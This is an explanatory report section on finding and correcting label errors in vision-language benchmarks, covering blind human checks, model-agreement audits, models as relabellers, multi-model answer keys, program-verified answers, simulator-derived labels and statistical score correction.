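To estimate how many labels are wrong, a benchmark maker needs a random sample. Reviewers who look only at the cases annotators flagged will learn about difficult cases but miss the mistakes annotators were confident about. If 5% of the labels in a sample of 300 are wrong, the margin of error is about 2.5 points. Taking each question from a different video helps, because errors tend to cluster within a video. The sample should also contain enough "yes" and "no" answers to estimate a separate error rate for each, because the two kinds of answer go wrong for different reasons.

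The people who label this sample must work blind, seeing the video and the question but not the listed answer or the enriched narration. For a question about an absent object, they need instructions to search the whole video. The resulting human-checked subset can be used to estimate the error rate and, later, to correct models' scores. Blind labellers also make mistakes, so a disagreement with the answer key does not prove that the key is wrong. Someone has to check each disagreement against the footage, and should see both answers only at that stage. A second blind labeller can catch some of the cases where the first agrees with a wrong key.

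The benchmark maker then has to publish the share of labels that this process changed, separately for each task and for "yes" and "no" answers, with the reasons. For EGOILLUSION, most of this work may already be done. Seth and colleagues had experts verify 1,000 questions drawn at random from all six tasks. If the experts couldn't see the listed answers, the share of those answers they found wrong would give the error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, assuming the rate is near 5% and the errors are independent. If they could see them, that share would give only a minimum error rate.

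## Detecting label errors and relying less on one model

Few benchmark makers publish a blind check of their labels. After release, nobody is likely to rewatch 1,400 videos without some hint of where the mistakes are. Model answers from ordinary testing provide one such hint. If several models give the same answer and the answer key has a different one, either the models share a mistake or the key is wrong.

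### Suspect questions in saved results

Degtiarev and colleagues built this idea into VLMEvalKit, a toolkit that runs vision-language models on benchmarks and saves their answers. Their 2026 audit layer adds six checks, most of which need only the saved files. One check reads the option letter in each answer and skips answers where it can't find one. It then flags any question on which the models agree with one another but not with the answer key.

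On MMStar, with three small models, it flagged 134 of 1,500 questions (8.9%) where every readable model answer was the same option but the answer key listed a different one. It flagged 14.4% of the questions about fine visual detail, but at most 6.8% of those about mathematics and reasoning. An earlier version of the code filled gaps in the models' answers with answers from the key, which hid all but 12 of the 134 questions.

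Nobody compared the 134 questions with their pictures, so we don't know how many of the labels are wrong. Degtiarev and colleagues call the questions candidates for human review, because their models often made the same mistakes. Another team collected new human labels for MMStar and found errors at a similar rate, but not necessarily in the same questions.

Another check is to run the models again without the pictures. The three models were on average exactly as accurate without the picture as with it on 303 questions (20.2%), slightly more than the 17.0% expected by chance. On a benchmark built from narrations, the same check could find questions that models can answer from general knowledge alone, such as what someone used to stir rice.

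The audit did not work on yes/no questions, which make up most of EGOILLUSION. Degtiarev and colleagues tried it on HallusionBench, a set of 951 yes/no questions about images. The agreement check failed because it relies on option letters, and there were none. The comparison with and without images was no better than chance at identifying the questions designed to depend on the image.

A program could easily be made to recognize "yes" and "no", but agreement between models would still be weak evidence of a label error. Suppose three models each get 40% of the questions wrong, roughly as the best models did on EGOILLUSION in 2025. Even if the answer key is perfect and the models' errors are independent, all three will give the same wrong answer to 0.4³, or 6.4%, of yes/no questions, which would be about 450 false alarms among EGOILLUSION's 7,000 closed questions. With four options and wrong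 answers picked at random, the rate is only 0.7%. Adding more models makes chance agreement rarer, but it doesn't remove the mistakes they share.

### When every model fails

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how often the label is wrong when every model fails a question. He used ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which people had since relabelled from scratch. According to the new labels, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong overall, compared with 61% among the 1,892 photographs that all 66 classifiers in his main group got wrong.

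A classifier fails on a correctly labelled photograph only if it misjudges the picture. On a wrongly labelled one, it also fails when it is right. As more classifiers are added, at least one of them usually gets a correctly labelled photograph right, so these photographs drop out of the set that everyone fails. The wrongly labelled ones drop out much more slowly. Guo writes the relationship as

share of wrong labels among the failures = π × c / f

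where π is the share of wrong labels in the whole collection, c is the share of those wrong labels that every classifier fails, and f is the share of all photographs that every classifier fails. Here π is 11.1% and f is 3.8%, so c must be about 21%. The corresponding figure for correctly labelled photographs is below 2%.

When all 66 classifiers disagree with an image's label, that is therefore a good sign that the label is wrong, but this check finds only about a fifth of the wrong labels. In the other four fifths, at least one classifier gave the same wrong label. The classifiers were trained on ImageNet's labels, so they may have learned some of its annotators' confusions.

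Some benchmarks, such as ImageNet-Hard, include only items that models fail, to make the test harder. Guo matched about half of ImageNet-Hard's pictures to the relabelled photographs, and for 32% of these, none of the answers the benchmark accepts was correct. In his experiments, each halving of the share of pictures kept multiplied the share of wrong labels by about 1.4. ATAD, which generates test questions and normally keeps those the solver fails, runs a similar risk of keeping faulty questions, although another model first checks that each question is fair.

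Human selection after the filter can help. ImageNet-A also consists of pictures that a classifier misclassified, but people then chose the clear ones with a single object. One annotator, working blind, found wrong labels in 10% of a sample of ImageNet-A, about the same rate as in ImageNet as a whole.

Guo found a similar pattern in questions about pictures. In VQA v2, ten people answered each question and the most common answer became the official one. For 19% of the questions in his sample, fewer than half of the ten had given the official answer. That share was 66% among the questions that six vision-language models all failed. A disputed answer isn't necessarily wrong, but an answer key that accepts only one answer will penalise models for giving another reasonable one.

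### Scores can hide label errors

Correcting the labels in ImageNet-Hard raised the best model's accuracy by only one point. Guo first added the classes people had found in the pictures to the accepted answers, and accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%, but this scoring still accepted the old wrong labels. When he accepted only the classes actually in the picture and left out pictures with none, the same model's accuracy on the remaining 4,767 rose from 64.3% to 65.3%.

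The small change is the net result of two larger ones. The model gained credit for 26% of the answers that the old key had marked wrong and lost credit for 13% of those it had marked right. In the terms of the earlier yes/no formula, it repeated the key's mistakes nearly half the time, so the points it gained from them almost cancelled those it lost. A stable score after correction therefore doesn't prove that the original labels were good. The order of the models changed only modestly, with those in the top ten moving by up to two places.

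### Models as relabellers

Guo also tested whether models could do the relabelling. He had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol check each label, and counted a label as wrong only if both flagged it. The table gives precision and recall for detecting wrong labels. The first three rows compare the models' verdicts with the new ImageNet labels, and the last two compare them with one annotator's blind labels.

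| Pictures | Wrong labels (%) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ImageNet photographs | 11 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| ImageNet photographs that classifiers fail | 50 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| ImageNet-Hard, pictures from ImageNet | 32 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet-Hard, other sources | 41 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet-A | 10 | – | 0.07 |

The two models did best on photographs that classifiers fail on, where half the labels were wrong. On random photographs, 32 of 292 labels were wrong. The models rejected 22 labels, and 7 of those rejections, almost a third, were mistaken. If these had been yes/no labels and a program had flipped all 22, it would have corrected 15 errors, missed 17 and introduced 7, reducing the number of wrong labels from 32 to 24.

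On ImageNet-A the models caught only one of 14 wrong labels. From the second row alone, a benchmark maker would have expected them to catch nine or ten. Models can help decide which labels people should check first, but benchmark makers need to measure the models' accuracy again on each new kind of picture, and a person still has to settle each case.

### Several models writing one key

Instead of repairing a key afterwards, a benchmark maker can build it so that it depends less on one model. Yuan and colleagues, who measured self-bias in seven language models, propose a remedy called Silencer in which several models make the test together:

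1. Each model lists topics and other attributes for the questions, then merges its list with the best ideas from the others.
2. Each model writes questions and labels from its merged list.
3. A randomly chosen model rewords each question.
4. All the models answer each question. The one that wrote the label sees their answers and reasoning, and can change the label.
5. A program draws questions from all the tests to make one combined test, taking more from those with higher weights.

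The weights in the last step are meant to favour the tests with the least self-bias. Measuring self-bias directly would require a human-made test, so Silencer uses the combined test instead. It starts with equal weights and calculates each model's score on the combined test. It then gives more weight to the individual tests whose scores correlate best with the combined scores, and repeats the calculation until the weights settle.

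Yuan and colleagues tried this on mathematics, language understanding and common-sense reasoning. On average, the correlation between models' scores on the machine-made and human-made tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833, while self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009. Their results for mathematics, with one of the two question-writing methods they tried, show where the improvement came from:

| Version of the test | Self-bias | Correlation with the human-made test |
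|---|---|---|
| One model makes the test | 0.121 | 0.786 |
| With label calibration only (step 4) | 0.111 | 0.830 |
| With merged topics, rewording and label calibration | 0.100 | 0.837 |
| The same, with the tests combined equally | 0.022 | 0.922 |
| The same, with weights | 0.014 | 0.939 |

The changes to individual questions removed only about a sixth of the self-bias. Most of the reduction came from combining the tests, because a model that supplies a third of the questions can benefit from its own labels only on that third. Combining the tests spreads the errors among several models without correcting them. With o3-mini as the judge, label accuracy rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's labels became slightly worse.

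This approach is weakest where the models share errors. Suppose three models each get 10% of yes/no labels wrong, and the majority answer is used as the key. If their errors are independent, 2.8% of the key is wrong. If instead all three are wrong on the same 5% of the questions and their remaining errors are independent, 5.8% of the key is wrong. That is still better than any one model's labels, but all three models share most of the key's errors. Each model therefore scores 95.3% against the key, although only 90% of its answers are correct, while a perfect model would score 94.2%.

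Half-hidden objects are a likely source of such errors in video. Yuan and colleagues worked only with text, so their results don't show how much a mixed group of vision-language models would help with video.

### Checking answers by program

In *Trust but Verify*, Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues describe PROVE, a benchmark in which a program must confirm each machine-written answer before it enters the answer key. They started from photographs with detailed human captions, which averaged 136 words. A language model turned each caption into a scene graph, which lists the objects, their attributes and the relations between them. A typical graph has about 41 entries.

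GPT-4o then used the caption and graph to write 10 to 15 questions per picture, with answers. For every question, it also wrote a short program that looks up the answer in the graph. For example, if the question is how many puppies there are, the program finds the entry for the puppies and returns their count. PROVE drops the question if the program crashes or returns an answer that differs in meaning from GPT-4o's.

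Of the programs, 18.3% failed to run and 9.8% returned the wrong answer. Further filters removed about half of the remaining questions, including duplicates and ambiguous ones. The final benchmark has 10,600 questions. Three people judged each of 170 sampled questions, and by majority vote 98.2% of the answers were correct, which leaves about three wrong. These answers were far more accurate than the unchecked machine labels in Yuan and colleagues' experiment.

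The program checks the answer against the graph rather than the photograph, so if the graph includes a toaster that isn't in the photograph, the program will still confirm it. The check therefore depends heavily on the quality of the captions, and PROVE's came from people trying to describe everything. A graph built from GPT-4o's object lists for EGOILLUSION would include the mistakes in those lists, and a program would confirm them.

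Even a detailed caption leaves things out, which is a particular problem for questions about absent objects. Prabhu and colleagues scored free-text answers with a program that looked up each claim in the graph. True details missing from the caption counted as false, so the program underestimated truthfulness by 15%. When they added a model that checks the photograph for each claimed detail, the program overestimated truthfulness by 11%. With that model, the truthfulness scores had a correlation of 0.57 with human ratings, compared with 0.30 for GPT-4o-mini as a judge.

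### Labels from a simulator

A benchmark built in a simulator can take its labels from the simulator's own data, so no model has to recognise the objects in a scene. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents BeTTER, a benchmark for models that control robots. At each moment, its simulator records how far away everything is, which pixels belong to each object, and where each object is in two and three dimensions. BeTTER uses these records as the answer key for questions about positions, counts and progress through a task, to avoid the spatial mistakes that vision-language models make.

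Such a record could also be used to check whether a kettle is visible in any frame, provided the kettle is labeled correctly. Models still have some influence on BeTTER's data. Gemini helps specify the tasks, and a search program finds 3D objects that match the descriptions. Vision-language models also write some open-ended descriptions and questions, which can contain the usual errors of model-written text.

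EgoPoint-Bench, the benchmark in *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?*, tests whether models can identify what a person is pointing at in a first-person view. Its simulator places an arm in front of the camera, turns the index finger towards a chosen object and traces a straight line from the fingertip. If something blocks the line, the simulator discards the scene. The target is therefore known exactly. A generative model used this information to write the questions, but people who inspected the simulated test set found and corrected errors in 3% of it.

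The main drawback is that simulated scenes may not predict performance on real ones. EgoPoint-Bench has 1,929 simulated test questions and 1,162 real ones, which volunteers recorded with smart glasses. Four commercial models scored as follows:

| Model | Simulated (%) | Real (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 57.7 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.2 | 71.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.4 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 54.8 | 66.8 |

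Of the four models, GPT-5 mini scored highest on the simulated questions and lowest on the real ones. The simulated scores are within three points of each other, so their order means little, but the same models are up to eleven points apart on real images. The simulated test alone would not have revealed that gap. The two sets have different objects and different mixes of questions, so poor realism may not fully explain why their results differ.

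Training on simulated data can still improve a model's performance on real images. After training only on simulated examples, Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 58.3% to 81.4% on the simulated test and from 58.1% to 72.0% on the real one. The smaller gain on real images suggests that part of what it learned was specific to the simulator.

BeTTER's developers repeated some of their tests with a physical robot arm. They told it to put a lemon in a basket when there was no lemon, and it picked up another object from the table. This supports their claim that the failures are not limited to simulation, but they tested only one model this way, on a few simple tasks.

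Real kitchens are also full of half-used packets, steam and clutter, and a simulator can record a cup as half full only if someone has programmed it to represent that. As a compromise, HD-EPIC linked real video to 3D models of the participants' kitchens, which took a lot of human labour.

### Correcting the score

A benchmark maker can also leave a faulty key in place and correct the scores. One method, prediction-powered inference, uses a human-checked subset to measure how far the machine key misjudges a model, and adjusts the model's score by that amount:

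corrected accuracy = accuracy on the machine key + average of (human-key score − machine-key score) on the subset

The score for each question is 1 if the key counts the answer as right and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a model scores 88% on a machine key of 8,000 questions, and people relabel 400 of them. On those 400, the model's answers compare with the two keys like this:

| | Right by the human key | Wrong by the human key |
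|---|---|---|
| Right by the machine key | 316 | 36 |
| Wrong by the machine key | 4 | 44 |

The model scores 352 out of 400 (88%) on the machine key and 320 out of 400 (80%) on the human key. The average difference is −8 points, so its corrected accuracy is 88 − 8 = 80%.

The 400 human labels alone would also give 80%. The other 7,600 questions make the estimate more precise. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give its variance as

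variance = Var(machine-key score) / N + Var(human-key score − machine-key score) / n

where n is the number of questions in the subset and N is the number outside it. With N = 7,600, the first term is tiny. The second is fairly small too, because the keys give different scores on only 40 of the 400 questions. The 95% margin of error is 3.1 points, compared with 3.9 for the human labels alone. To get the same precision without the machine key, people would have to label about 645 questions.

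If the machine key is poor, the basic formula can be less precise than the subset alone. A refined version avoids this by giving the machine key less weight when its scores are poor predictors of the human ones. In this example, it reduces the margin to 3.0 points.

These margins assume the questions are independent. If several come from the same video, the real margin is wider. The method also treats the human labels as correct, so any mistake the human labellers share with the machine key remains in the corrected score.

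### Why each model needs its own correction

The correction has to be calculated separately for every tested model, because the same answer key can raise one model's score and lower another's. Dorner and colleagues prove that an answer key can reverse a ranking. For example, an annotator model might answer 80% of a set of yes/no questions correctly. Three newer models answer all of those correctly too, along with some that the annotator got wrong, and their true accuracies are 85%, 90% and 95%. Scored against the annotator's answers, they get 95%, 90% and 85%, because each question they get right and the annotator got wrong is marked as an error.

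High overall agreement between the keys doesn't rule this out. If a model gets the same score from the machine and human keys on 90% of the questions, its accuracy on the machine key can still be up to ten points too high or too low. Without further assumptions, the machine key is guaranteed to rank two such models correctly only if they are more than 20 points apart. The top four models on EGOILLUSION were 0.7 points apart in their published averages, so this guarantee would require agreement of more than 99.6% for each.

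*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes another approach, which builds a judge model's error rates into the estimate. It uses the true-positive rate, the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The basic arithmetic is

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

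The table above gives a true-positive rate of 316/320, or 98.75%, and a false-positive rate of 36/80, or 45%. With these rates, the formula corrects the measured 88% back to 80%.

These rates also depend on the tested model. The 45% is so high because the example tests the annotator model on the benchmark it annotated, where many of the mistakes it repeats are marked correct. The rates would be 90% and 10% for the competitor described in the section on self-bias, which is equally accurate but makes independent errors. Applying the competitor's rates to the annotator model would produce an estimated accuracy of 97.5% instead of 80%.

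For yes/no and multiple-choice questions, this need not require more human work for each model, because the same 400 human labels can be used to score every model. Open-ended answers take more work, since a person may have to mark each model's answers separately.

### The limit on savings

Dorner and colleagues also worked out how many human labels such methods can save. The answer depends on how closely a model's scores on the two keys correlate, question by question. They prove that, for right/wrong scoring and a random subset, no unbiased method can make n human labels worth more than

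n / (1 − correlation²)

labels without the machine key. More machine-labelled questions can't raise this limit.

They then show that the squared correlation is at most one half when the machine's scores are no more accurate than the tested model's answers. On yes/no questions, this condition means that the annotator model is no more accurate than the tested one. Adding the machine key is then at best equivalent to doubling the number of human labels, so it can save at most half of the human labelling.

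Suppose a strong model gets 95% of yes/no questions right, the machine key is 90% right, and their errors are independent. The key marks 14% of the model's answers as wrong, but only 4.5% of all answers are real failures marked as wrong, while 9.5% are correct answers to mislabeled questions. People still have to separate the two groups, so the key helps little. The squared correlation between the key's marks and the answers' actual correctness is 0.25, so 400 human labels combined with the key give at most the precision of about 535 human labels alone.

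In the earlier example, the key was 90% right and the model 80%, so the limit of two did not apply. When the key has half as many errors as the model, as it did there, a more general version of the theorem allows a factor of up to four, but the actual gain was only about 1.6.

Dorner and colleagues found small gains in practice too. They calculated the largest possible saving for models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers. With right/wrong scores, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It stayed below two even when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B, which is weaker than GPT-4. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its final answers increased the saving somewhat, but it still did not exceed two when the tested model was stronger than the judge.

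Larger savings are possible when labelling is much easier than taking the test. A human narration may give an annotator model that advantage for handled objects, but much less of it for background objects and sounds.

A correction could work well for the models in EGOILLUSION's published table, because their scores, near 59%, are probably far below the key's accuracy. Suppose the 1,000 questions that experts verified also had blind labels, and that scoring a model with those labels instead of the key changed its result on 5% of the questions but left its average score the same. If the questions are treated as independent, the model's corrected score would have a margin of error of about 1.8 points, compared with 3.0 from the 1,000 blind labels alone. For a future model that is more accurate than the key, the correction could make those 1,000 labels at most as informative as 2,000 labels used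 alone.
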